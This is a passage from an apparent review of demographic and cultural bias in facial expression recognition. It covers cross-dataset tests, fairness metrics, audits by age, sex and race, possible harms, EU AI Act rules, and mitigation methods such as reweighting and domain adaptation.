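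Hughson and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist cultures, which value group harmony, suppress negative emotions, which gives the classifier less information. They rank the Filipino group as the most collectivist and the North American group as the least, but the Filipino classifier did marginally better than the Persian one. A simpler explanation is label quality, since a classifier learns poorly from labels that annotators disagree on. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.83 for the North American clips, 0.59 for the Persian ones and 0.40 for the Filipino ones.

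Most of the North American clips came from video blogs, talk shows and reality television, while many of the others came from films and drama series. North American disgust was often a reaction to unpleasant food, whereas Persian and Filipino disgust was more often moral disapproval of another person. Moral disapproval may involve less nose wrinkling in any culture. The annotators labelled whole clips, but the classifier judged single frames, some of which probably did not show the labelled emotion.

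The test sets were also small. After the researchers balanced the emotions, each culture had about 60 clips, and they used a quarter of these, about 15, for testing. At 37% accuracy, the standard error for 15 independent clips is about 12 points, so the gap between 37% and 47% could easily be chance. The study also reports highly significant differences between cultures in most of the action units, but the researchers treated thousands of frames as independent although many came from the same clip. The patterns of movement did differ, and some of the differences may be cultural, but the test cannot separate culture from the type of programme.

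### Separating the causes of a drop

The mix of expressions is the easiest cause to remove. A tester can average recall across the expressions, as in the recalculation for FaceReader and DeepFace, or use the same number of pictures of each expression from every dataset. The same approach works for age and sex if both datasets include enough people in each group. It could not fully correct the Taiwanese comparison, because KDEF and RaFD include no older adults.

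Each test set also needs a subject-independent reference score, which JAFFE probably lacked in several of the studies. Commercial developers could have trained on KDEF and RaFD, since both are well known, and this would give their programs an advantage on the Western faces.

Separating a difficult dataset from an unfamiliar population takes training in both directions, much like the balanced design Matsumoto required for human judges. Suppose researchers have two Western datasets and two Taiwanese ones. They train one classifier on the first Western set and another on the first Taiwanese set, and test both on the two remaining sets. These figures are invented for illustration:

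| Trained on | Tested on the second Western set | Tested on the second Taiwanese set |
|---|---|---|
| First Western set | 80% | 65% |
| First Taiwanese set | 70% | 75% |

The Western classifier is 15 points worse on the Taiwanese faces than on the Western ones, while the Taiwanese classifier is 5 points better on them. If d is the extra difficulty of the Taiwanese test set for any classifier, and m is the loss from training on one population and testing on the other, then d + m = 15 and d − m = −5, so d = 5 and m = 10. The mismatch therefore accounts for 10 of the Western classifier's 15 points, and the harder test set accounts for the other 5. If both classifiers had been 15 points worse on the Taiwanese faces, m would be zero, and the whole gap would come from the pictures or their labels.

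None of the studies above trained a classifier on each of two populations and tested both classifiers on other datasets from both populations. da Silva and Pedrini trained on each population but had only one Japanese dataset, JAFFE, so the effects of its photography and posing can't be separated from the effect of its subjects being Japanese. Li and colleagues had two test sets for each population but no classifier known to be trained on Taiwanese faces.

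Even in a complete design, m would include the effect of anything that the two datasets from one population share. If both Taiwanese studios used softer lighting than the Western ones, the calculation would count the effect of lighting as a population effect. Converting every picture to greyscale, aligning the faces and using one resolution, as Gaya-Morey and colleagues did, removes some of these differences. Photographing both populations in one studio with the same instructions would remove more. Annotators from both populations could then label all the pictures. If accuracy on the Taiwanese faces rose when testers used the Western annotators' labels, part of the gap would come from differences in how the two groups of annotators read the faces.

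The remaining mismatch could still come from the shape of people's faces or how they move them. To tell which, a tester could ask trained posers from both populations to make identical movements, as in JACFEE, and compare the classifier's results on these with its results on freely posed expressions. If the gap appeared only for the free poses, recruiting more Taiwanese people to copy Western expressions would not fix the classifier, and developers would have to record how Taiwanese people show anger and sadness.

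## Error gaps between groups and the harm they can do

In an audit, the auditor runs one finished classifier on a set of faces, sorts the faces by sex, age or race, and checks whether the classifier performs equally well on each group. This differs from a cross-dataset test, which compares performance across collections of pictures. Equal performance can be defined in several ways, and a classifier can meet one definition while failing another.

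### Equal accuracy and equal recall

Write Y for the correct label of a face, Ŷ for the program's label and G for the person's group. Equal accuracy means that the program is right equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = Y | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = 2)

Equal recall, which computer scientists call equal opportunity, means that for every expression e the program finds the same share of the faces that show it:

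P(Ŷ = e | Y = e, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = e | Y = e, G = 2)

The table gives invented results for two programs, each tested on two groups of people who show only happy and angry faces.

| | Share of faces that are happy | Recall, happy | Recall, angry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, group 1 | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Program A, group 2 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Program B, group 1 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
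| Program B, group 2 | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% |

Program A has equal accuracy for both groups, but it misses three times as many angry faces in group 1 as in group 2. Program B has equal recall for both groups, but its accuracy differs by 24 points because group 2 has more angry faces, which the program misclassifies more often than other faces.

Stoppel and Frintrop, in *Investigating Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, found something like program A's pattern in a real network, ESR-9. They tested it on web pictures, with about 50 faces for most combinations of seven expressions, two sexes and three races. Accuracy was 47.1% for men and 45.9% for women, and ranged only from 45.5% to 48.0% across the races. But recall for sadness was 74% for Asian men and 46% for African-American women. That gap is about three standard errors, though it is the largest of 105 possible pairwise comparisons,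 and chance could produce at least one gap that wide up to about 30% of the time.

Neither test covers false alarms, such as calm people whom the program labels angry. Suppose a security camera scans 1,000 people from each of two groups, and ten people in each group look angry. The program finds eight of the ten in each group, so recall is equal. If it also labels 5% of the other faces in group 1 angry and 10% in group 2, guards receive about 50 false alarms for group 1 and 99 for group 2. A stricter test, equalised odds, requires both recall and the false-alarm rate to match across groups. Measurement invariance is stricter still, because the program must also make the same kinds of mistake in both groups.

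### Audits by age

In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) audited programs that detect action units. They used nine datasets with action unit codes, including CK+. Four coders estimated people's sex, age and ethnicity where this information had not been published. The datasets contain 526 people in just over a million video frames. About 71% of the frames show people aged 20 to 30, and 62% show Euro-Americans.

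The coding also provides the missing demographic figures for the 118 people in CK+ who have emotion labels. The coders judged 81 of them (69%) to be women. They judged 94 (80%) to be Euro-American, 14 African-American, five Asian and five Hispanic. This mix is nearly the same as that of all 210 people recorded.

Pahl and colleagues tested OpenFace and NISL2020, a network that came second in a 2020 competition. They left out the datasets each program was trained on.

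| Age | People, NISL2020 | F1, NISL2020 | People, OpenFace | F1, OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 13 | 0.72 | 18 | 0.39 |
| 15–24 | 166 | 0.62 | 96 | 0.37 |
| 25–34 | 219 | 0.60 | 34 | 0.38 |
| 35–44 | 23 | 0.57 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 45–54 | 9 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 55–64 | 9 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 65–74 | 5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 75–84 | 1 | 0.22 | none | none |

The researchers conclude that both programs work best on people under 34 and get sharply worse after that. Performance clearly declines with age, but the evidence is thin. NISL2020's steep fall comes after 44, and OpenFace's figures for everyone over 34 rest on eight people. Picture quality may also explain part of the drop. Many of the older people come from a set of low-quality videos of patients with shoulder pain, on which NISL2020 scored only 0.27 overall, while most of the children come from a dataset with unusually clear images.

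Lian and Celiktutan (2025), in *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models*, used much more data. They trained eight networks on AffectNet and measured recall on test pictures that other researchers had labelled by hand for apparent sex, age and race. They objected that earlier audits had reported gaps without checking whether chance could explain them, so they ran a permutation test on each gap. The test shuffles the group labels 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. They treated a gap as statistically significant only if this happened less than 5% of the time.

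The table shows their results for one network, a Swin Transformer. Each cell gives the widest gap in recall, in percentage points, that passed the test, followed by the group with the lower recall.

| Expression | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | none | 10.9, Asian | 15.3, 20–39 |
| Fear | none | 16.6, Asian | 25.3, 70 and over |
| Disgust | 9.0, men | 5.7, Indian | 34.2, 70 and over |
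| Happiness | 4.9, men | none | 3.1, 40–69 |
| Sadness | 3.2, men | 11.8, Indian | 33.1, 20–39 |
| Anger | 9.3, women | 7.8, Black | 30.1, 70 and over |
| Neutral | 2.4, men | 5.8, Indian | 25.2, 70 and over |

Age gaps are the widest for every expression except happiness. People over 70 fare worst on four of the seven expressions, but adults in their twenties and thirties have the lowest recall for sadness. Children under four have the highest, probably because toddlers that annotators label sad are often crying.

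Lian and Celiktutan's permutation test is lenient because it always compares the best-recognised group with the others and tests only in that direction. If two groups were recognised equally well, it would report a gap about 10% of the time instead of 5%, and more often with five age groups. Even if a fifth of the 56 comparisons passed by chance, that would be about 11, but 39 passed. Most of the gaps are therefore real, though a single small one, such as the 2.4 points for neutral faces, is less certain.

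### Why another audit found the smallest gaps by age

Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, reached the opposite conclusion about age. They trained or fine-tuned seven networks on AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB combined, and applied four fairness tests to each: equal recall, equalised odds, demographic parity (every group is given each label equally often) and treatment equality (every group has the same ratio of missed faces to false alarms). For each test they took the expression with the widest gap, and they averaged the four results. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap ranged across the networks from 20 to 28 by race, 13 to 19 by sex and 7 to 12 by age.

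The two audits' results on age probably differ because they compared different age groups. Hosseini and colleagues used the program DeepFace to estimate ages, and it placed about 98% of the faces between 16 and 53. Only 0.3% were 15 or under and 1.0% were over 54. They also required at least 1,000 pictures per group. If that applied to their 22,858 validation pictures, it would have excluded the youngest group (about 70 pictures) and the oldest (about 230), leaving a comparison of people aged 16 to 32 with people aged 33 to 53. Gaps between younger and middle-aged adults were often small in Lian and Celiktutan's audit too. Their figures for people aged 20 to 39 and 40 to 69 differ by less than two points for surprise, fear and sadness.

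Guessed labels are a wider problem. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that DeepFace classifies race with 68% accuracy on one benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could affect the size of the gaps, but argue that comparisons between networks remain valid because they used the same guesses for all of them. Lian and Celiktutan tested the practice by replacing the human labels with guesses from two programs they had trained. For every expression, the guessed labels correctly showed which sex was recognised best. They gave the wrong best-recognised racial group for two or three of the seven expressions, and the wrong age group for three or five.

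Hosseini and colleagues also compared types of network. ViT, which uses the transformer design now common in language models, had the widest gaps, with an overall score of 19.0. ResNet, an older convolutional network, had the narrowest, at 14.6. POSTER was the most accurate network but not the fairest, with a score of 15.5.

The ranking depends partly on treatment equality, a ratio that varies widely when errors are few. Without it, the scores run from 10.7 to 12.8, and the image-and-text model CLIP replaces ViT as the worst. But Lian and Celiktutan also found wider gaps in transformers than in convolutional networks, and narrower gaps in larger networks of both types. Together, the two audits give moderate support to the idea that network design affects the gaps, though the gaps vary much less between networks than between expressions.

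The same study's ranking of the four datasets deserves little weight. Hosseini and colleagues combined seven measures of bias into one score, which ranged only from 27.9% for FER2013 to 30.4% for AffectNet. One of the seven, their new Conditional-Entropy Bias Index, should be near zero when knowing a person's race tells you little about the emotion label. In their table of the pooled data, 43% of the white faces and 40% of the Black faces are labeled happy, and the formula gives less than 1% for the white group and about 7% for the Black group, but they report about 90% for race in every dataset.

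### Audits by sex and race

Gaps by sex and race often change direction from one program to another. Pahl and colleagues found that OpenFace detected action units best in African-Americans, with an F1 score of 0.45 against 0.37 for Euro-Americans, although Euro-Americans dominate the available training data. NISL2020 did best on Asians (0.64) and worst on African-Americans (0.54). OpenFace did slightly better on men and NISL2020 on women.

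The direction of the gap can also change with the test pictures. FaceReader and DeepFace lost the most accuracy on Taiwanese people's angry and sad faces, but Lian and Celiktutan's network recognised sadness better in Asian faces than in any others. Each gap is therefore specific to a program and a set of pictures, so a buyer can't assume that competing programs have the same weaknesses.

The most serious failure that Pahl and colleagues found was in face detection, before any classifier ran. The separate program that NISL2020 uses to detect faces found only 48.8% of the African-American faces, compared with 95.1% of the rest. Most of the missed faces came from BP4D, a dataset with soft lighting and a dark blue background, where the detector found 20% of the African-American women's faces and 7% of the men's. On a brighter dataset it found 86%. Enhancing the contrast did not solve the problem.

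An auditor who scores only the faces that a program detects will miss its failure to detect others. When the researchers counted every undetected face as wrong on every action unit, the F1 score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for African-Americans, but only from 0.64 to 0.62 for Asians. Equal accuracy on detected faces is therefore weak evidence that a program works equally well for each group, unless the auditor also reports how many people from each group it failed to process.

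### Children

Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five networks trained on AffectNet, which mostly contains photographs of adults, on four sets of children's photographs. Accuracy was 66% to 96% on posed studio pictures and 49% to 64% on CAFE, a more varied set of photographs of children aged two to eight. All five tended to mistake fear for surprise. On CAFE, they on average labelled 56% of the fearful faces as surprised and 38% correctly.

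The largest accuracy gap was between open-mouthed faces (46%) and closed-mouthed faces (69%), and a gap of 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers adjusted for the mix of expressions. By race, accuracy was 61% for white children, 60% for Black children and 53% for South Asian children. The researchers infer that skin tone does not explain the errors, since it would have lowered the scores of Black children most. But the South Asian group had only ten children, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

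The audit does not isolate the effect of age. The five networks scored 44% to 68% on AffectNet's test pictures, and two of them scored lower on these than on CAFE. Children in good photographs may be easier to classify than adults in bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not match the recording conditions for children and adults.

### Negative emotions in Black faces

Lauren Rhue's 2018 paper *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* reported a well-known example of a gap in false alarms. According to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*, Rhue ran 400 official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*,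 Rhue reports that Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

Rhue compared players with matching smiles, since Black players might have smiled less. Face++ still scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. For example, it scored Darren Collison, who is Black, nearly as high for anger as for happiness, and much higher for anger than Gordon Hayward, who is white, though both were smiling. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

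The study covers one profession, and both services have changed since. It also lacks an independent label for each player's expression, so it cannot measure error rates. It relies instead on the difference in results between players with similar smiles, which is harder to explain away than a difference in averages.

Khan and Stinson later tested two networks, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, on pictures from the FairFace dataset. They took up to 50 faces for each combination of apparent race and predicted emotion and checked by eye which were smiling. Of the faces that the networks had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23% of the white faces were smiling, compared with 30% of Latino faces, 33% of Black faces, and 35% to 38% of Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces.

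These shares also depend on how often each group smiles, so they are not false-alarm rates. Suppose a program labels 5% of smiling faces and 50% of unsmiling faces negative in every group. If half the people in a group are smiling, 9% of its negative labels are given to smiling faces, but if 70% are smiling, 19% are. Khan and Stinson treat any excess over the white figure as bias, which is valid only if the groups smile about equally often in FairFace.

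Lian and Celiktutan's network had lower recall for anger on Black faces, meaning it missed more of the angry ones. They compare this with Rhue's result and with research showing that people associate Black faces with hostility, but a network that overused the label "angry" for Black faces would tend to have higher recall for anger there, as well as more false alarms. Recall alone doesn't show whether current networks repeat the error Rhue found. To find out, an auditor has to count the calm Black faces that a program labels angry, but few published audits report false alarms for each expression and group.

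### What a systematic error does to a person

A random error on one picture may cancel out over a longer recording, but a systematic error accumulates. Suppose an employer uses software that labels 100 frames of each video interview and rejects any candidate with five or more angry frames. All the candidates are calm, but the software mislabels 2% of frames as angry for one group and 4% for another, with errors independent across frames. It will reject about 5% of the first group and 37% of the second. Doubling the error rate produces about seven times as many rejections, and a candidate who sees only the rejection cannot discover the reason.

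People can avoid some errors by changing how they behave, but that is a burden too. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a business-school publication, that African-Americans often have to show exaggerated positive emotion to seem as positive as other people. A Black sales assistant might need "huge smiles" to pass as pleasant. An employer that scored staff with software that had the same bias would make that extra effort a condition of the job.

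In policing, the harm comes from acting on false alarms. With the security camera described earlier, about 93% of the alerts about group 2 would be about people who did not look angry. An officer who approaches expecting hostility may provoke it, which would make the alert seem correct. A teacher who received an alert that a calm pupil was angry could provoke the pupil in the same way.

Missed expressions matter more in care. A program that monitored nursing-home residents for distress would need to recognise fear and anger in old people, but Lian and Celiktutan's network scored 25 points lower on fear and 30 points lower on anger in this group than in the best-recognised age group. The frequent confusion of children's fear with surprise would be a problem in any tool meant to notice when a child is frightened. Staff who trusted the monitor might also check on people less often, so a missed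 expression could leave a resident or child worse off than if there were no monitor.

### The European Union's rules

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy. The European Commission's guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment, so the ban would cover the interview software in the example above.

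The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so differently at different times. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where an intrusive system could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. A pupil or employee usually can't refuse to take part.

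The definition of emotion recognition covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it does not cover a camera that detects tired drivers. The preamble also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The ban would therefore not apply to a program that counts smiles in staff photographs, unless the program used them to score job satisfaction.

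Most other emotion recognition, including by police, is legal but "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the people and place the system is meant for. A developer who trained only on JAFFE, CK+ or KDEF would struggle to meet these requirements for a system meant for the European public. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses against crime.

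The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to emotion recognition, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. The ban on using emotion recognition at work and in education remains in force.

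### Would equal accuracy make these systems acceptable?

Researchers who audit classifiers mostly treat unfairness as a problem that developers can fix. Pahl and colleagues ask dataset makers to record people's age, sex and ethnicity, include enough people from each group, and publish where a program works reliably. They add that a biased model can be harmless in the right setting, as when one that works well only on young adults is used to study university students. Hosseini and colleagues want developers to balance their datasets and build fairness into training, so that emotion classifiers can be used for mental health monitoring and even surveillance.

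The opposing view is that the purpose of these systems is itself mistaken. Khan and Stinson cite research that, like Barrett and colleagues' review, finds that facial expressions do not reliably show what people feel. They also cite the psychologist Alan Fridlund's theory that people use expressions to convey what they want in a social situation. On this view, a program that reads every group's faces equally well will still be wrong about what people feel, and better data will only make employers and police more confident in it.

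A program can even be equally accurate at recognizing two groups' expressions but less accurate at inferring one group's feelings. Suppose it detects scowls perfectly in both groups, and everyone is angry 5% of the time. In group 1, as in the earlier example about scowling, a scowl means anger 24% of the time. People in group 2 scowl 15% of the time when they are angry and 10% of the time when they are not, perhaps because they scowl when they concentrate, so their scowls mean anger only 7% of the time. An audit against expression labels would find no gap, but an employer who treated scowls as anger would be wrong more often about group 2.

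The two positions conflict less once it is clear what the software is for. Software that helps a patient practise a smile, or copies an actor's expression onto an animated character, needs only the visible movement. Better data can make it work equally well for everyone, and an audit can check that it does. But reporting whether a job applicant is angry requires a reliable link between the face and the feeling, which more diverse photographs cannot provide. Defending that use would require showing, for each group, how often the people the program labels angry really are angry.

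## Attempts to make classifiers work on more people

Khan and Stinson recommend that developers present facial expression recognition as a way to detect and transmit deliberate social cues, not to read feelings. Even with that narrower aim, error gaps between groups remain a problem. Developers have tried to close these gaps by giving rare training images more weight, changing what the network can learn about race, sex and age, adapting a trained network to new faces, and collecting images of faces from neglected populations.

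### Making rare pictures count for more

Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, used RAF-DB, which has labels for race, sex and age as well as expression. Their test set is 77.4% Caucasian, 15.5% Asian and 7.1% African-American, so Caucasian faces dominate the average loss. A developer can balance the groups by multiplying each picture's loss by one third divided by its group's share. This gives weights of 0.43 for Caucasian faces, 2.15 for Asian faces and 4.69 for African-American faces, so each group supplies a third of the total weight.

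Reweighting adds no new faces. The test set has only five frightened African-American faces, and the training set, which is four times as large and has a similar mix, has about 20. Heavier weights make the network fit those 20 pictures more closely, which could just mean it learns to recognize the people in them. In the composition experiments on AffectNet, balancing narrowed the gap between the sexes but not between races.

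Developers can also generate the missing pictures by taking a real photograph and changing only the person's apparent age, sex or race. *Counterfactual Fairness for Facial Expression Recognition* explores using such altered copies before, during and after training. The copies can also reveal bias. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed people's apparent age in celebrity photographs, and a smile classifier switched its answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" on 7% of the pictures. The method depends on the picture generator leaving the expression unchanged. If making a face look older also flattens the smile, the classifier may be right to change its answer, and training it to ignore the change would do harm.

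### Adding or removing group information

Xu and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The baseline received only the picture. The attribute-aware version also received the person's race, sex and age, so it could learn to treat the same features differently for different groups. The disentangled version was instead penalised during training for features that revealed a person's group.

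To do this, the researchers attached extra branches to the disentangled network that predict race, sex and age from its features. The total loss is

L = L(expression) + L(group) + α × L(confusion)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The confusion loss is lowest when a branch gives every group the same probability. For race, it is the average of −ln p over the three groups, which is 1.10 if each gets a third and 1.61 if the branch gives one group 80% and the others 10% each. The group loss trains the branches to predict as well as they can. Without it, a branch could give even probabilities by ignoring the features, which might still contain plenty of information about race.

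The researchers trained each version with and without augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, here cropped, rotated, mirrored or with higher contrast. The table shows the results with augmentation. Each accuracy is the average recall over seven expressions, and the two ratios divide the lowest group's score by the highest group's.

| | Baseline | Attribute-aware | Disentangled |
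|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 74.7% | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| African-American | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Asian | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Ratio by race | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Aged 0–3 | 80.2% | 71.9% | 65.0% |
| Aged 4–19 | 61.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Aged 20–39 | 74.9% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Aged 40–69 | 73.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Aged 70 and over | 60.8% | 54.3% | 62.2% |
| Ratio by age | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

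Xu and colleagues conclude that the disentangled network reduces bias best, but the gains are small. The average score for Asian faces rose 2.6 points. The test set has only ten angry Asian faces, each worth 1.4 points of that average, so two more correct answers among them would account for the whole gain. Differences in share of the dataset do not explain the gap between racial groups, because African-Americans were the smallest group and had the highest score.

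The improvement by age comes partly from a drop in accuracy for the youngest children. Accuracy for children under four fell by 15 points, while accuracy for people over 70 rose by only 1.4. If the youngest children had kept their original score, the ratio would have been 0.78 instead of 0.81. Their scores are also unreliable, since the test set has just two angry faces in that age group.

Augmentation alone raised the score for Asian faces from 60.0% to 67.8%, a larger gain than either fairness method produced. It helped the other groups about as much, so the ratio by race hardly changed. Without augmentation, the disentangled network scored lower than the baseline for all three racial groups, with 54.4% for Asian faces.

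On CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, the classifiers only had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. All the versions scored about 93%, with little difference between groups, so the fairness methods had almost nothing to correct. A later method in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) also removes group information, using a second network that tries to identify the group from the features. The paper reports better accuracy and less bias than earlier methods on RAF-DB, but some groups in that dataset are very small.

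If group information is hidden from a network, it cannot adjust for how strongly people in each country move their faces, an adjustment Cowen and colleagues had to make for Japanese viewers. Chen and Joo's correction for annotators' bias has the same weakness across cultures.

The attribute-aware network could work on more people, but the user has to supply each person's race, sex and age every time. Another program could estimate them, but audits have found errors in such programs.

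### Adapting a network to new faces

Domain adaptation adjusts a network trained on one dataset, the source, to work on another, the target. In *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias*, Li and Deng first tested how different seven datasets were. They cropped and aligned the faces and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset each face came from. It was correct up to 79% of the time on people not in its training data, compared with 14% by guessing, so the datasets differ in more than background and framing.

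Their method, ECAN, needs labelled source pictures but only unlabelled target pictures. Its main tool is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of features are:

MMD² = ‖average of φ(source features) − average of φ(target features)‖²

The function φ expands each picture's features into a much longer list of numbers, so that two sets of pictures whose features have the same average but a different spread still count as different. Adding the MMD to the loss pushes the network towards features that are distributed similarly in both datasets.

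Aligning the datasets' average features causes trouble when the datasets have different mixes of expressions. Suppose a feature measures how far the mouth has widened, and it is 8 for every happy face and 0 for every neutral face in both datasets. If half the source faces are happy and a tenth of the target faces are, the averages are 4 and 0.8. The feature already works equally well on both, but alignment would distort it to remove the difference.

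ECAN corrects for differences in how common each expression is in the source and target datasets by weighting each source expression by its share of the target divided by its share of the source. Suppose happy faces make up 50% of the source and 10% of the target, and the rest are neutral. Happy faces then get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and neutral faces 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If a feature averages 8 on happy faces and 0 on neutral faces, its weighted source average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0 = 0.8, the same as the target's. Since the target has no labels, ECAN estimates the target's shares from the network's own predictions.

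Matching the overall averages can still group frightened target faces with surprised source faces. ECAN therefore also aligns each expression separately. For example, it compares source faces labelled "fear" with target faces that the network currently classifies as "fear". The total loss is the ordinary expression loss plus weighted penalties for overall and per-expression mismatch.

The table gives accuracy for a network trained on RAF-DB 2.0, an enlarged version of RAF-DB with more angry, disgusted and frightened faces.

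| Target | No adaptation | Overall alignment, no reweighting | ECAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 54.3% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| CK+ | 78.0% | 82.4% | 86.5% |
| AffectNet | 49.3% | 48.8% | 51.8% |

ECAN gained 7.7 points on JAFFE and 8.5 on CK+. Simple alignment slightly lowered accuracy on AffectNet, whose mix of expressions is very different from the source dataset's. On CK+, accuracy was 85.2% with only reweighted overall alignment and 83.6% with only expression-by-expression alignment, so each helped.

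The JAFFE gain amounts to about 16 more correct answers on 213 pictures. The researchers used all of JAFFE, so the network apparently adapted, without labels, to the same pictures it was later tested on. The result therefore shows what adaptation can do for the ten women in JAFFE, and the gain might be smaller for other Japanese women. The researchers also tried up to 32 combinations of penalty strengths, and it isn't clear how they chose among them without target labels.

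ECAN depends on the network's initial predictions being mostly right. Li and Deng argue that when they average all the faces predicted to show an expression, the correct predictions outweigh the wrong ones. But if the network labels most of JAFFE's fear poses "surprise", alignment will draw those faces closer to the surprised ones and reinforce the error.

The method also cannot learn how another population labels faces. Li and Deng themselves say that annotators of different datasets interpret expressions differently. Unlabelled pictures don't show these differences, so the network will keep labelling faces as the source annotators would.

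### The same methods on equal terms

Published gains are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and training sets. In *Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen, Pu and colleagues (2020) rebuilt or reused 12 methods, trained each on RAF-DB with the same network, ResNet-50, and tested them on five datasets. They also included a network with no adaptation and their new method, AGRA. The table shows some of the results.

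| Method | CK+ | JAFFE | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.3% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Retraining on the network's own predictions | 77.5% | 54.0% | 61.3% |
| DFA | 64.3% | 44.4% | 50.9% |
| ECAN | 79.8% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| SAFN | 76.0% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| AGRA | 85.3% | 61.5% | 66.1% |

Of the 12 existing methods, nine beat the unadapted network on average, by 0.7 to 3.3 points, and three did worse. One of the better results came from a very simple method, in which the network labels the target pictures and then trains on those labels. DFA's developers had reported 63.4% on JAFFE after training a network of their own design on CK+. In the benchmark, DFA scored 44.4%, less than the unadapted network.

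ECAN kept solid gains of 7.1 points on JAFFE and 8.5 on CK+, but its accuracy on ExpW fell from 67.5% to 47.4%, which pulled its average slightly below that of the unadapted network. ExpW has more than 34,000 test pictures, so the drop is not due to chance. This is a serious practical problem because developers who use domain adaptation for lack of target labels can't easily notice such a drop.

AGRA combines features of the whole face with features from small areas around the eyes, nose and mouth corners. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a raised mouth corner looks similar in most datasets even when the faces and lighting differ. A second network learns to tell source features from target features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. AGRA beat the unadapted network by 14 points on CK+ and 11 on JAFFE, but by only one on ExpW. Chen and colleagues also built the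 benchmark and reimplemented several rival methods, so they may have tuned AGRA more thoroughly than the others.

The training data affected accuracy more than the network did. Without adaptation, switching training sets changed accuracy on a given test set by up to 70 points, while switching networks changed it by about 10.

### Datasets and models for particular populations

Chen and colleagues also built a training set of mostly Asian faces, the Asian Face Expression dataset (AFE). They downloaded about 500,000 face images from the film website Douban, had three or four people label each one, and kept only the 54,901 (about 11%) on which all of them agreed. AFE has thousands of subjects, far more than JAFFE, but keeping only images with unanimous labels probably favours clear, strong expressions, much as the selection rules for CK+ did.

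The researchers trained ResNet-50 on each dataset and tested it on the same five targets without adaptation.

| Trained on | CK+ | JAFFE | SFEW 2.0 | FER2013 | ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 71.3% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 54.5% | 67.5% |
| AFE | 61.2% | 57.3% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 52.0% |

The network trained on AFE did better than the one trained on RAF-DB on the Japanese faces in JAFFE, and worse on every other test set. This comparison is close to a two-way design, which can separate the effect of a difficult test set from that of an unfamiliar population. The RAF-DB network was 21 points worse on JAFFE than on CK+, while the AFE network was only 4 points worse. By this comparison, 12 or 13 of the 21 points come from JAFFE being harder for any network, and the other 8 or 9 come from the mismatch between the training and test populations.

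The estimate is rough because the gain from training on AFE is 15 more correctly classified pictures, from a dataset of ten women, and because AFE and RAF-DB also differ in size and selection. AFE's advantage on JAFFE shrank to 3.9 points with AGRA's adaptation and disappeared with the smaller ResNet-18, which scored 61.0% with either training set. Even so, the calculation suggests that recruiting Asian subjects fixes only part of the low scores on JAFFE.

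Datasets from other populations, such as Hughson and colleagues' Persian and Filipino clips or the two Taiwanese sets, are often too small to train a network and are more useful for testing one that is already trained.

A developer can also build a separate model for each population. Xu and colleagues describe a 2017 study that combined a commercial emotion service with a second classifier specialised in children's faces and reported a 17.3% improvement in recognition. But specialised models do not always close the gap. FaceReader's East Asian model was still less accurate on Taiwanese faces than its general model was on Western ones.

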